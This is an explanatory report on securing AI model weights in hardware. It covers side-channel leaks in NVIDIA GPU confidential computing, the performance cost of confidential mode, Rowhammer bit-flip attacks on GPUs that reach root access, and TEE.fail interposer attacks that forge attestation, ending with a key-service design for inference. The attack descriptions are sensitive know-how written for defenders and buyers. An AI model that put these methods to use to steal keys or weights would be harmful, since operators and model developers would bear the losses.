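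An attacker who can see the queue can tell when the driver makes calls. If a call takes up more than one slot, the number of slots identifies its type with high accuracy. The attacker can also change the pointers that mark which message comes next, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues say only that this may partially undermine the integrity of execution. They recommend encrypting the queue information too.

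On another path, the driver moves small amounts of data in and out of GPU memory with the GSP's help. The content is encrypted, but an attacker who can time the calls could tell large transfers from small ones. Across 4,394 transfers, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes.

The GPU encrypts its memory-fault reports, but the host can still detect when each one arrives because a pointer moves. Gu and colleagues rate the risk from this leak as low because faults are rare.

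Two of the paths have weaknesses that come from SEC2, which can decrypt data but not encrypt it. The first is unified virtual memory, which moves data between CPU and GPU memory automatically. It relies on SEC2 to set up its protected command channels, but SEC2's own command queue is unprotected in shared memory. An attacker might redirect SEC2 to a forged list of commands, though SEC2 checks their signature and should reject them. The second path is memory scrubbing, which erases data that the customer no longer needs. The driver signs the scrubbing commands but doesn't encrypt them, so the host can see memory being released. The signal that reports a finished scrub is unprotected, so the host could tamper with it.

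The sixth path, CUDA, is NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. This path matters most because it carries the model weights and the users' data. CUDA's main components are closed-source, so Gu and colleagues could see only which keys it requested. They worked out what CUDA should encrypt but couldn't confirm that it does, so they marked its status as unknown.

Asad and Grunseid found some evidence on a B200 that the software encrypts bulk transfers. While they copied 8.25 GiB from the GPU to the CPU, they counted 17,505 calls to the decryption library, covering 8.44 GiB in total. This doesn't rule out leaks in the smaller structures that CUDA also sends, such as the arguments of each program.

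None of the leaks in the study exposed a model's weights or a user's prompt. In their conference slides, Gu and colleagues conclude that the system secures bulk data "but not always the context around it". That summary is fair, although the protection of bulk data over CUDA is only inferred. Gu and colleagues disclosed all their findings to NVIDIA's security response team, and their paper doesn't report a reply. Older NVIDIA drivers signed scrubbing commands with a key that also had another use. Newer drivers have two keys reserved for scrubbing, although one is still unused.

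The results may not apply to Blackwell, because Gu and colleagues tested one Hopper GPU with older drivers and NVIDIA has since changed the hardware and software. A Blackwell GPU may expose different registers, appears able to start its GSP another way, and has encrypted NVLink connections that the study could not examine. However, Blackwell still uses staging buffers, so it could well have some of the same leaks. Finding out would require repeating the tests on Blackwell.

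### What confidential mode costs

The best measurements for Blackwell come from Asad and Grunseid (June 2026), who compared confidential and normal mode on the same server, with the same disks and B200s. Both list their affiliation as Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, benefits if customers accept the overhead of confidential computing. They also report many unfavourable results, which makes the favourable ones more credible.

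In the main reported result, well-configured inference under confidential computing loses about 1 to 3% of its throughput, measured in tokens (pieces of text) per second. With stock software, the loss can be 30 to 40%. Training on eight GPUs takes 10 to 13% longer with the recommended settings.

| Workload on B200 GPUs | GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, Qwen3-8B, stock software | 1 | 34 to 39% lower throughput |
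| Inference, Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | 1 | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
| Inference, MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 4 | 1.5% lower throughput |
| Inference, MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 8 | 2.8 to 3.6% lower throughput |
| Inference, MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 8 | 14% lower throughput |
| Training, 43-billion-weight model | 8 | 11% longer per step |
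| Training, 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% longer per step |
| Training, 41-billion-weight model, 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% longer per step |

The arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost the same speed in both modes. Nearly all the slowdown comes from communication between the CPU and the GPU or between GPUs.

The large loss with stock software comes mostly from scheduling. SGLang, a program for serving language models, normally prepares the next step while the GPU is working and copies finished tokens back to the CPU in the background. In confidential mode it has to wait for each copy, so the GPU sits idle between steps. With 64 simultaneous requests, GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker thread, which restored the overlap and removed almost all the loss.

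The slowdown from encrypting NVLink is harder to remove in software. In the tests, encryption reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by 10 to 18%, depending on the type of transfer, and raised the delay for small messages from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The effect on a user depends on how much the GPUs communicate. They exchange the most data while processing the prompt, so a long answer spreads that delay over more tokens. Splitting each layer of the model across fewer GPUs also helps. With MiniMax-M2.7, four GPUs had about half the percentage loss of eight and still delivered 94% of the throughput.

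NVIDIA reports that inference reaches "up to 98%" of normal performance. The table in its blog post, for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on B300s, gives throughput losses of 1.0 to 7.5% across 14 combinations of load and prompt length. Only two of the 14 reach 98%, and the average loss is about 3.9%. NVIDIA also used patched versions of the serving software, so a customer with unmodified software shouldn't expect 98%.

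Asad and Grunseid tested the same Qwen model on eight B200s and found a loss of 8.3% with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and 32 simultaneous requests. NVIDIA measured a loss of 1.0% under similar conditions. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the two tests used different GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid asked for answers a quarter as long and switched off the overlap between scheduling and computation. Both sets of numbers come from companies with something to sell, so an independent test would be valuable.

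*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), a benchmark study of the older H100, describes the penalty for computation inside the GPU as minimal, citing earlier work by NVIDIA's engineers. NVIDIA also reported that the H100's arithmetic and memory bandwidth were unaffected. NVIDIA measured the encrypted link between CPU and GPU at roughly 4 GB per second, compared with about 10 GB per second in the B200 tests. The two machines had different processors and software, so the change in GPU generation may not explain the improvement.

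### Why many small jobs are slow

A GPU program consists of many small jobs called kernels, such as a single matrix multiplication. The CPU submits each one, and in confidential mode the submission goes through an encrypted command channel. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per submission in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode.

They then wrote a simplified imitation of a language model, which needs about 181 submissions for each step of text generation. A step took 2,644 microseconds in normal mode and 6,358 in confidential mode. The submissions account for only part of the difference:

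- Measured rise: 6,358 − 2,644 = 3,714 microseconds.
- Rise due to submissions: 181 × 12 = 2,172 microseconds.
- Remainder: 3,714 − 2,172 = 1,542 microseconds, or about 42% of the rise.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown to the submissions and don't explain the remainder separately. But they call 12 microseconds a minimum, and they measured about 31 microseconds per launch on a machine with eight GPUs in confidential mode. The submissions would account for the whole rise if each took about 20.5 microseconds longer. That is plausible because it lies between those two values, but the paper doesn't establish it. Copying the result back to the CPU is unlikely to be the main cause, since it took only 5.3 microseconds per step in a smaller test.

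A CUDA graph removes most of the overhead. It records a sequence of kernels so that the CPU can submit them as a single unit. The GPU does the same arithmetic, but the CPU no longer sends 181 separate submissions through the encrypted channel. With the whole step in one graph, the step took 2,500 microseconds in normal mode and 2,589 in confidential mode, an increase of less than 4%.

Real serving software gains less, because it often can't record a whole step as one graph. In one test, vLLM, another program for serving models, split the graph at every attention layer and still made about 185 submissions per step. Confidential mode added 2.28 milliseconds to each step, or about 12 microseconds per submission. The simple estimate works well here. With a batch of eight requests, throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Larger batches would reduce the percentage loss,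 because each step would do more work for roughly the same number of submissions.

### Loading a terabyte of weights

The slower link between CPU and GPU matters most when a model is loading. If the software divides a model's 1 TB of weights evenly among eight B200s, each GPU receives 125 GB, which fits in its 183 GB of usable memory. At 10 GB per second, the transfer takes 12.5 seconds.

This is a minimum because it assumes that all eight GPUs load in parallel at full speed, which requires the rest of the server to supply 80 GB per second. Fetching the file from storage and decrypting it for the first time could easily take longer. More CPU threads per GPU don't help, since only about one processor core at a time handles the encryption for each GPU. With 16 threads, transfers to a single GPU slowed from 10.2 to 5.4 GB per second.

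Asad and Grunseid give a lower speed of 3.5 GB per second elsewhere in the paper, without explaining the difference. At that speed, loading would take about 36 seconds. Normal mode reached 51.6 GB per second in the same comparison, which would cut the time to about 2.4 seconds.

A delay of 10 to 35 seconds hardly matters if the model then runs for days, but it matters much more if the GPUs can't hold all the weights and the software has to keep moving them between CPU and GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid therefore recommend keeping the whole model on the GPUs.

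Systems that run a model across several servers normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly, but NVIDIA lists it as incompatible with confidential mode. The data has to pass through the CPU and the encrypted staging buffers at both ends instead. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure this overhead, so their figure of 1 to 3% applies only to models that fit in a single server.

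## Side channels, memory bit flips and physical attacks

Firewalls and encrypted links restrict which software can read a customer's data. An attacker can still try to infer the data from the behaviour of shared hardware, corrupt the memory that the protections depend on, or attach equipment to the machine. Anyone who can run a program on a GPU, even from another country, can have that program time its own work or disturb the GPU's memory, but attaching equipment requires physical access to the server. A buyer deciding which attacks to worry about should therefore start with who can run code on the machine and who can open it.

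### Watching shared hardware

Programs that share a GPU also share its memory and internal links, so each can slow the others down. A user can time their own program to infer something about what another is doing. On some cloud services, customers' programs take turns on a GPU, and NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service lets them run at the same time.

Some of these timing differences reveal how the GPU manages its memory. When GPU memory is nearly full, a new allocation is delayed while the driver moves other data to the CPU's memory. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan et al., 2026) shows that an ordinary program can use this delay to tell when the driver has made room for more page tables, which record where each program's data is stored. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) reports another delay on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. A test program that normally finished in 4.5 milliseconds took 7.6 milliseconds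 when the GPU had to repair a flipped bit. Neither delay reveals another user's data, but both helped the researchers attack the GPU's memory.

Lin, Qu and colleagues cite studies in which side channels on GPUs leaked model parameters and the contents of a screen. They also cite *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024), which describes reading a language model's responses from data another program left in GPU memory. The wipe at the end of each confidential session should prevent that kind of leak between customers, but Gu and colleagues found that the host can still see message timings on the H100.

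Side channels are usually too slow to copy a large model. At 10,000 bits per second, leaking a 397 GB weight file would take about ten years, but leaking a 256-bit key would take less than a thirtieth of a second. The key to a stolen encrypted weight file is therefore a much better target.

### Encrypted memory that repeats itself

The memory encryption in Intel's and AMD's server processors leaks information because it is deterministic, meaning the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *Poster*, a summary of their TEE.fail attack, that Intel uses a cipher mode called AES-XTS, which mixes the memory address into the encryption. A value therefore looks different at two different addresses, but it looks the same each time a program writes it to the same address.

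Here is a toy example of how that can reveal a key. A program signs messages with a secret key, which it reads two bits at a time. For each pair, it copies one of four table entries, numbered 0 to 3, to a fixed place in memory. Before it starts on the key, it writes all four entries there in order. The attacker knows this from the program's published code but can see only the ciphertext.

| What the program writes | Deterministic encryption | Encryption that changes every time |
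|---|---|---|
| Entry 0, during set-up | 9F | 9F |
| Entry 1, during set-up | 3C | 3C |
| Entry 2, during set-up | B2 | B2 |
| Entry 3, during set-up | 71 | 71 |
| Entry for key bits 1 and 2 | 3C | E4 |
| Entry for key bits 3 and 4 | 71 | 0A |
| Entry for key bits 5 and 6 | 71 | 5D |
| Entry for key bits 7 and 8 | 9F | C8 |

With deterministic encryption, the attacker matches the last four rows to the first four and gets entries 1, 3, 3 and 0. This reveals that the key begins 01 11 11 00 in binary, without the attacker having to break the cipher. The attacker can't do this with the last column because no value in it repeats.

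Programmers often protect keys with constant-time code, which performs the same steps whatever the key is. This protection doesn't help here because the leak comes from the values in memory, not from the timing. Chuang and colleagues used the same approach on real signing code, where the table holds multiples of a point on an elliptic curve.

Earlier attacks on AMD's confidential virtual machines needed only software, because the hypervisor could read the encrypted memory and look for repeats. AMD's Zen 5 server processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding that blocks the hypervisor from reading it. But the ciphertext still repeats on the wires to the memory chips, and anyone who can tap those wires can read that ciphertext.

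### Flipping bits from software

A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, with the cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh every row regularly, every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6 memory. Opening a row also drains a little charge from the neighbouring rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program opens one row many times between refreshes, which can flip a bit in a neighbouring row that the program has no permission to write to. Researchers have known about this in CPU memory since 2014.

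GPUHammer (2025), from the University of Toronto, was the first Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA GPU's own memory. It produced only eight bit flips, but Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards* reports that these were enough to cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. One flip can do a lot of damage because computers store fractions with an exponent. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the exponent's top bit turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768.

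A bit flip can also give an attacker control of the machine. The GPU keeps its page tables in its own memory, and each entry maps a program's address to a block of physical memory. In GPUBreach, the attacker's program flips a bit in one of its own entries so that the entry points to another page table. The program can then edit that table and give itself access to all of the GPU's memory. Lin, Yan and colleagues used this access to read secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library and the weights of a language model. They also altered one branch instruction in a mathematics library, which reduced the accuracy of some models from as much as 80% to 0% without changing their weights.

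GPUBreach then extends the attack from the GPU to the CPU. The IOMMU, a hardware component, limits which parts of the CPU's memory a device can reach. GPUBreach bypasses it by corrupting data that the driver legitimately shares with the GPU. Bugs in the driver then make it write to the wrong place in memory. Because the driver runs with the operating system's privileges, the attacker gets a root shell, a command line with full control of the computer.

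Two other teams published similar attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, in 2026. Both need the IOMMU to be off, which is the default in most computers' start-up firmware, according to Xakep's *Новые Rowhammer-атаки работают против машин с видеокартами Nvidia* (2026). GeForge produced a root shell on an RTX 3060, a consumer card. Reports differ on how far GDDRHammer goes. heise online's *GPUBreach* says it doesn't lead to a root shell, while a co-author quoted in TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* says it can read and write all of the CPU's memory. The difference matters little in practice, because an attacker who can do that can take over the machine.

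### Why GPUThor flips so many more bits

Memory makers responded to Rowhammer with target row refresh, a circuit that looks for frequently opened rows and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers also open many decoy rows so that the circuit misses the row that does the damage, but each decoy leaves them less time to open that row.

GPUHammer opened that row about once per refresh interval of up to 1.9 microseconds, or about 16,800 times in 32 milliseconds. On the four GPU models that Lin, Qu and colleagues tested, the most vulnerable cells flipped after 12,300 to 15,800 openings, so GPUHammer was only just reaching them.

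GPUThor opens the row up to 6.6 times as often, or roughly 111,000 times in 32 milliseconds. Earlier attempts to favour one row failed because the GPU merges repeated requests for the same row into one, but Lin, Qu and colleagues worked out how to keep the requests separate. They also found that target row refresh acts only about once every 72 intervals on these cards, far less often than earlier researchers had assumed.

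| Attack | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000, error correction off | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy |
| GeForge | 18 | Root shell on an RTX 3060 machine, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Root shell, IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Access to the CPU's memory, IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Root access with error correction on |

The rates in the table come from Lin, Qu and colleagues, who took the figures for the older attacks from the original papers. TechRadar gives GDDRHammer 129 flips per memory bank instead of 94.8. Across the four models, GPUThor's rate ranged from about 72,000 flips per GB on the A4000 to 377,000 on the A5000. Blacksmith, a leading attack on CPU memory, reaches up to 550,000.

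More flips also make the attack much faster. With error correction off, an attacker needed 21.9 hours to take over an A6000 machine with GPUHammer's method and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's. Most of the time saved is in finding a usable flip, since only some positions in a page table entry help the attacker.

### Error correction on GPUs

NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction after GPUHammer (TechRepublic, *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*, 2025). Error correction uses 6.25% of the memory on the affected workstation cards and can slow programs by up to 10%, so people often leave it off. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud providers renting out such cards with error correction off by default.

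The GPU stores one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets it repair one flipped bit. If two bits flip, it can detect the error but not repair it. Three flips can look like a single error in a different place, so the GPU flips a fourth bit to correct it and continues with wrong data.

The earlier attacks flipped too few bits to produce many double errors. With error correction off, GPUThor produced 387 double flips and two triple flips across four banks on each of the four cards. Lin, Qu and colleagues then attacked four banks of an A6000 with error correction on, and recorded 94 errors that the GPU could not correct and one that it corrected wrongly without detecting the mistake.

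Each unrepairable error makes the GPU unusable until somebody resets it. The errors occurred about once an hour, and Lin, Qu and colleagues estimate that this rate would keep a cloud GPU out of service 22.7% of the time. After nine such errors in one memory bank, the GPU reports that it is defective, so a dishonest customer could cause the errors deliberately and claim a free replacement.

An attacker can also use these errors to take over the computer:

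- The triple flip gave root access even with the IOMMU on, because the GPU never noticed the error and the attacker's program kept running. But only one such flip turned up in four banks.
- Double flips were much more common, and 26 of the 94 were in useful positions. The GPU stops all programs about 10 milliseconds after a double flip, but the final step takes less than one. This route worked only with the IOMMU off.

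Both routes took about four days of preparation, followed by an attack of under two minutes. On this card, error correction increased the time an attacker needed from about a minute to several days. The delay is useful, especially if administrators watch the error counts, but it won't stop an attacker who can keep running code on the same GPU for that long.

The A6000 is the only card on which the paper demonstrates the takeover with error correction enabled, because the other three cards were rented and the provider gave no way to enable it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the takeover worked on all four models with error correction enabled. Lin, Qu and colleagues will present the work at the CCS conference in November 2026, and The Next Web reports that they will release their code on 15 November.

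### Do the bit flips reach AI data centres?

Every successful attack in the table was on a consumer or workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The large data-centre GPUs use HBM, and there is little evidence about attacks on it. Lin, Qu and colleagues tried GPUThor on an A30, a server card with HBM2, and found no bit flips. The Next Web reports that NVIDIA saw none on cards with HBM2e either.

Memory type doesn't explain all of GPUThor's failures, because it also failed on the A10 and L4, which use GDDR6. Lin, Qu and colleagues suggest that these cards may not be vulnerable at all, or may have a different version of target row refresh that a more sophisticated attack might defeat. They tested only 1 GB of memory on each card, with patterns developed for other GPUs, so finding no flips is weak evidence that a card is safe. They also cite a 2023 laboratory study of Rowhammer in HBM2 chips. According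 to Lin, Yan and colleagues, NVIDIA's notice on Rowhammer suggests that GPUs from the Ampere to the Blackwell generation may be affected.

Lin, Qu and colleagues say that silent errors from triple bit flips would still allow a takeover on the A100, an older data-centre GPU, because its error correction is no stronger. However, they did not produce a triple flip on an A100 in their study. The newer HBM3 and GDDR7 memories add error correction inside the memory chip, but it is also less reliable when several bits flip at once.

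Developers running models on H100s or B200s therefore have good reason to commission Rowhammer tests, but Rowhammer is not yet a proven way to compromise these GPUs. Confidential mode also makes an attack harder, because other tenants can't run programs on the same GPU. The attacker would have to get code into the developer's own virtual machine, perhaps through a software package that the developer downloads.

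NVIDIA updated its guidance on 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research, summarises the notice and its advice:

- Turn on error correction and the IOMMU together, and don't rely on error correction alone.
- Use data-centre products where security matters most.
- Watch for memory errors, unexpected resets and repairs to memory rows.
- Review which users share a GPU.

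NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host computer. GPUBreach and the triple flip both got past an IOMMU, so "limit" is more accurate. OSG adds that a driver update can't fully fix the problem because the flaw is in the hardware. Lin, Qu and colleagues would prefer stronger error correction or memory that counts how often each row is opened, but both would need new chips.

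When the first root exploits came out in spring 2026, Sims noted in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that nobody had reported a real-world Rowhammer attack. Criminals can often find an easier way into a server, but that may change once working code is public.

### TEE.fail and the memory bus

TEE.fail (2025) taps the wires between a server's processor and its memory, where the repeating ciphertext is visible. The researchers, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and van Schaik, LLC, built an interposer for DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. It fits between a memory module and its slot and copies the signals to a logic analyser, which records them.

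Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, using second-hand equipment and simple soldering tools. The lower price matters because companies that rely on TEEs have often dismissed physical attacks as practical only for well-funded laboratories.

The interposer records only one memory channel, while an Intel server needs at least eight memory modules, or 16 channels, to run TDX. The attacker must therefore also control the operating system, to move the interesting data to the right module and pause the enclave at the right moments. In practice, the attack suits someone who both runs the server and can physically open it.

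On Intel machines, Chuang and colleagues attacked the enclave that certifies each machine's attestation keys. They recovered its secret key from a single signing operation, on a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign a report that any software they chose was running in a genuine TDX virtual machine, when it was running with no protection.

This also undermines GPU confidential computing, even though the attack doesn't break the GPU itself. Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU's attestation report and used a real GPU report from a different computer. They tested this on dstack, a toolkit that Phala Network offers for running programs in TDX. A notebook service and a chat interface for a language model both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running outside any TEE.

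The GPU's report was accurate, since it came from a real NVIDIA GPU with approved firmware. But only the virtual machine could confirm that this GPU was doing the customer's work, and the virtual machine was fake. A stronger link between the CPU and GPU reports, such as one that the GPU's hardware signs, could make it harder to use a report from a GPU that isn't doing the work, but the customer would still need a CPU whose key nobody had stolen.

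Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, inside a confidential virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 server. Neither AMD's ciphertext hiding nor OpenSSL's constant-time signing code prevented the attack.

The WireTap and Battering RAM attacks came out shortly before TEE.fail. They also used an interposer but worked only on older DDR4 memory, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains. NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing depends on the newest confidential virtual machines, which run on DDR5 servers, so TEE.fail was the first of the three to show that the same weakness affects AI servers.

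### Can vendors leave physical attacks out?

Intel and AMD said in their advisories on TEE.fail that attacks requiring physical access are outside their threat models. Whether that exclusion is reasonable depends on who has physical possession of the machine. Chuang and colleagues accept that the vendors designed these products for data centres, where the operator is supposed to provide physical security. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves are meant to protect against.

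If a developer runs its model in its own locked data centre, an intruder would have to get past the guards, fit an interposer and take control of the operating system, all without being noticed. It seems reasonable to rely on locks, cameras and staff checks to prevent this.

The stolen key doesn't have to come from the data centre. An attacker could buy a similar server, extract its key at home and use that key to pass off an unprotected machine as a genuine TEE. If the developer's key service accepts any up-to-date Intel processor, it could send the attacker the key for the weights, however secure the data centre is. To prevent this, the developer needs a list of its own processors and a key service that rejects all others.

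A rented server is harder to defend, because the operator has both the physical access and the control of the host that TEE.fail requires. A large cloud company can split these powers between employees, which makes it difficult for one dishonest technician to carry out the attack. At a small company, one person may well have both. Confidential computing still protects customers from remote intruders and other tenants, but even those who bought it to avoid trusting the operator have to trust the operator not to open the machine.

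When the owner is hostile, the exclusion leaves out the main threat. Chuang and colleagues found this problem in real blockchain projects, some of which let anyone join with their own server if it passes attestation. On BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions, a dishonest operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without detection.

Secret, a network for private contracts, was worse off because all its validating machines share one master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from one machine's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network. A developer that gives many servers the same key for its model weights would have a similar problem, since an attacker would need only one server. A government that relies on reports from chips abroad, such as reports of their location, has to assume that some owners would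 try to steal the keys that sign those reports.

### Lists, better encryption and sealed enclosures

The quickest remedy is to trust machines more selectively. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are starting to check that a server is in a known cloud, or to list individual processors in secure places. A key stolen from any other processor is then useless. But somebody has to keep the list accurate, and it doesn't protect against an attacker who works at an approved site.

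Mixing a counter into each encryption and increasing it at every write would address the cause, because the same data would look different each time it was written, as in the last column of the toy example. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers had stronger encryption than its server chips have now, but it protected at most 512 MB of memory. Intel gave up some of that strength to protect up to 1 TB.

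Larger memories need more storage for the data that protects them. If every 64-byte block needs an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte tag that reveals tampering, one terabyte of data needs another 250 GB for counters and tags. Designers can reduce this overhead, but they also have to stop an attacker from restoring an old block together with its old counter and tag, which requires further checks on each read. The counters, tags and checks all slow the memory down.

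Tags would also help against Rowhammer, because the processor would detect that data with a flipped bit no longer matched its tag. Lin, Qu and colleagues list such integrity protection among the defences that could stop their attack. Encryption without tags gives weaker protection, because a flipped bit in encrypted memory usually turns a whole block into nonsense. The attacker can't easily choose the result but can still do damage.

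None of this can be added to servers already in use. Intel has indicated that no update can change the memory encryption in its current processors, so Chuang and colleagues expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Until new processors arrive, programmers can protect the most sensitive data themselves. A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes one method, which adds a changing 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data before encryption so that the ciphertext doesn't repeat. This doubles the space needed, which is acceptable for a key but impractical for a model's weights. Buyers of GPUs that encrypt their own memory should also ask whether the ciphertext repeats and whether the chip detects changes.

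The other approach is to keep people away from the wires. Hardware security modules have done this for decades, and their designers distinguish three levels of protection. Tamper evidence, such as a numbered seal, leaves a visible trace when someone opens the case. Tamper resistance makes the case difficult to open, for example by embedding the circuits in hard resin. Tamper response uses sensors to detect an attempt and erases the keys before the attacker can reach them.

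Tamper evidence suits a locked data centre, where the developer's own staff can inspect the seals. It is less useful to someone who rents a server on another continent, unless an inspector they trust visits regularly. It does little to protect secrets from a hostile owner, who may not mind breaking the seal to get the key. Protecting against such an owner requires an enclosure that erases the keys when it detects tampering.

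An AI server is much harder to enclose than a bank's security module. The server gives off far more heat, so the enclosure has to let coolant in and out without leaving room for a probe. Power and data cables also have to pass through it. The enclosure would have to cover the CPU and its memory modules along with the GPUs, because TEE.fail defeated GPU attestation without tampering with a GPU. Technicians also need to replace failed parts, and every authorised repair would require erasing the keys and setting the machine up again.

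Soldering the memory to the board would at least remove the slot that the interposer fits into. Readers of Schneier's blog objected that an attacker could clip a device onto the chip's pins, and that a remote customer has no good way to check that the memory is soldered.

An enclosure that erases keys needs power for its sensors, normally from a battery, even when the server is unplugged. Otherwise an attacker would unplug the server first. If the battery runs flat in a warehouse, a safe design has to erase the keys, which leaves an honest owner with a machine that looks as if someone attacked it.

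## Protecting model weights during inference

A developer has to combine encryption, attestation and a TEE to keep its weights secret while customers use the model, and must decide who may approve code and manage keys. The weight-file example described the path from cloud storage to the GPU in the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. It didn't cover who writes the program that receives the key, what that program may send out, or what happens when a check fails.

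### A complete design, step by step

The design assumes that the developer, the customer and the company running the servers all distrust one another. It also assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host's operating system and storage.

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a master key that stays inside a key service. It destroys any unencrypted copies left over from training.
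2. Engineers write a small program, the loader, to decrypt the weights and run the model. The parties review its source code for leaks. A build server compiles it, and the key service adds its hash to a list of approved programs.
3. The server's operator starts the loader in a TEE and copies in the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key.
4. The loader sends the key service an attestation report and the encrypted data key. If the report matches the approved list, the service decrypts the data key and returns it in a form that only this TEE can read.
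5. The loader decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted link.
6. Prompts and answers travel through a single tunnel between the loader and the host. The loader has no other connection, and its code must never put weights into the tunnel.
7. The key service logs every decryption, so that the developer can investigate any it didn't expect.

The loader contains no secrets, so the parties can publish its code. It is also generic, so one version can serve many models and rarely has to change. This makes it practical for reviewers to study the code closely.

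Whoever compiles the source code could add something that isn't in it, so reading the source isn't enough. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source and checks that the results are identical. The compiler and other build tools need checking too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk which showed that developers were downloading build tools for Intel's SGX over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

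Suppose a law firm wants a summary of a contract. Its software checks the TEE's attestation report, takes a public key from it and encrypts the contract so that only the TEE can read it. A program on the host forwards the encrypted bytes. The loader decrypts the contract, the GPU generates a 500-token summary, and the loader encrypts it and sends it back. About two kilobytes of text leave the machine. The key service is not involved, because it released the key to the weights when the server started. NVIDIA likewise describes attestation as a one-time event at start-up that adds no delay to individual requests.

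If an intruder takes over the host and restarts the server with a loader altered to write the decrypted weights to disk, the loader's hash will be different. The key service will then refuse the key request and log it, so the intruder will still have only an encrypted file.

The intruder could then try an old, unaltered loader with a known bug. Its attestation report is genuine, so the key service will refuse again only if the developer removed the loader's hash from the approved list when retiring that version. Otherwise, the service releases the key to a program that the intruder knows how to break into. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The intruder could also start the current loader in debug mode, which lets him watch it run, so the key service has to check for that setting as well as the hash.

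### Where to keep the master key

A cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient choice, but an administrator can change its access policy, as in the weight-file example. A developer can keep the key away from the cloud provider by running a key service on its own machine, but it then has to build the service, secure its connection to the servers and verify attestation reports correctly. A mistake in the code that checks signatures would let an attacker pass off any program as the approved one.

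The key service can also run inside a TEE, so that the master key never exists anywhere else. Some TEEs have no permanent storage for secrets, so the key is held only in encrypted memory and the TEE must never shut down. A developer would presumably want several copies running, since losing them all would make the encrypted weights useless.

For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. An intruder cannot send requests to the service while it is offline.

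### Whom the published designs protect

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a system the company was building for its own use. Most of its inference software changes often, so Anthropic keeps that software outside the trusted boundary. A small loader runs on a separate virtual machine and appears to the other software as an accelerator. It accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which checks that several engineers have reviewed the code.

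This arrangement protects the weights and customers' prompts from bugs and intruders in the rest of Anthropic's inference software. It gives much less protection from the cloud provider. Anthropic wrote that the features for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator were not yet well established, so it would rely on its providers to secure the data centre and the hypervisor. Prompts also appear unencrypted on a separate server that turns them into tokens. Anthropic called the work early research and said it was too soon to predict which features it would produce.

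OpenAI had asked for similar technology a year earlier in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), which proposed six security measures. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*, one of them was for GPUs to prove their identity cryptographically and for weights to stay encrypted until loading. This would protect the developer if someone copied the file. OpenAI's research systems in 2024 relied on more conventional controls. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists Microsoft's login service, role-based access rules, separated networks and a key management service.

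The evidence since OpenAI's 2024 proposal mostly shows what the company intends to do. In a later security statement for its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI linked back to the proposal and promised that nobody would get access without its direct approval. Its job advertisement for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* refers to the company's "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements" for hardware. OpenAI has also designed an inference chip called Jalapeño with Broadcom, and plans to start deploying it by the end of 2026. OpenAI could build the features it once asked other companies for into this chip, though the plan alone doesn't show that it has.

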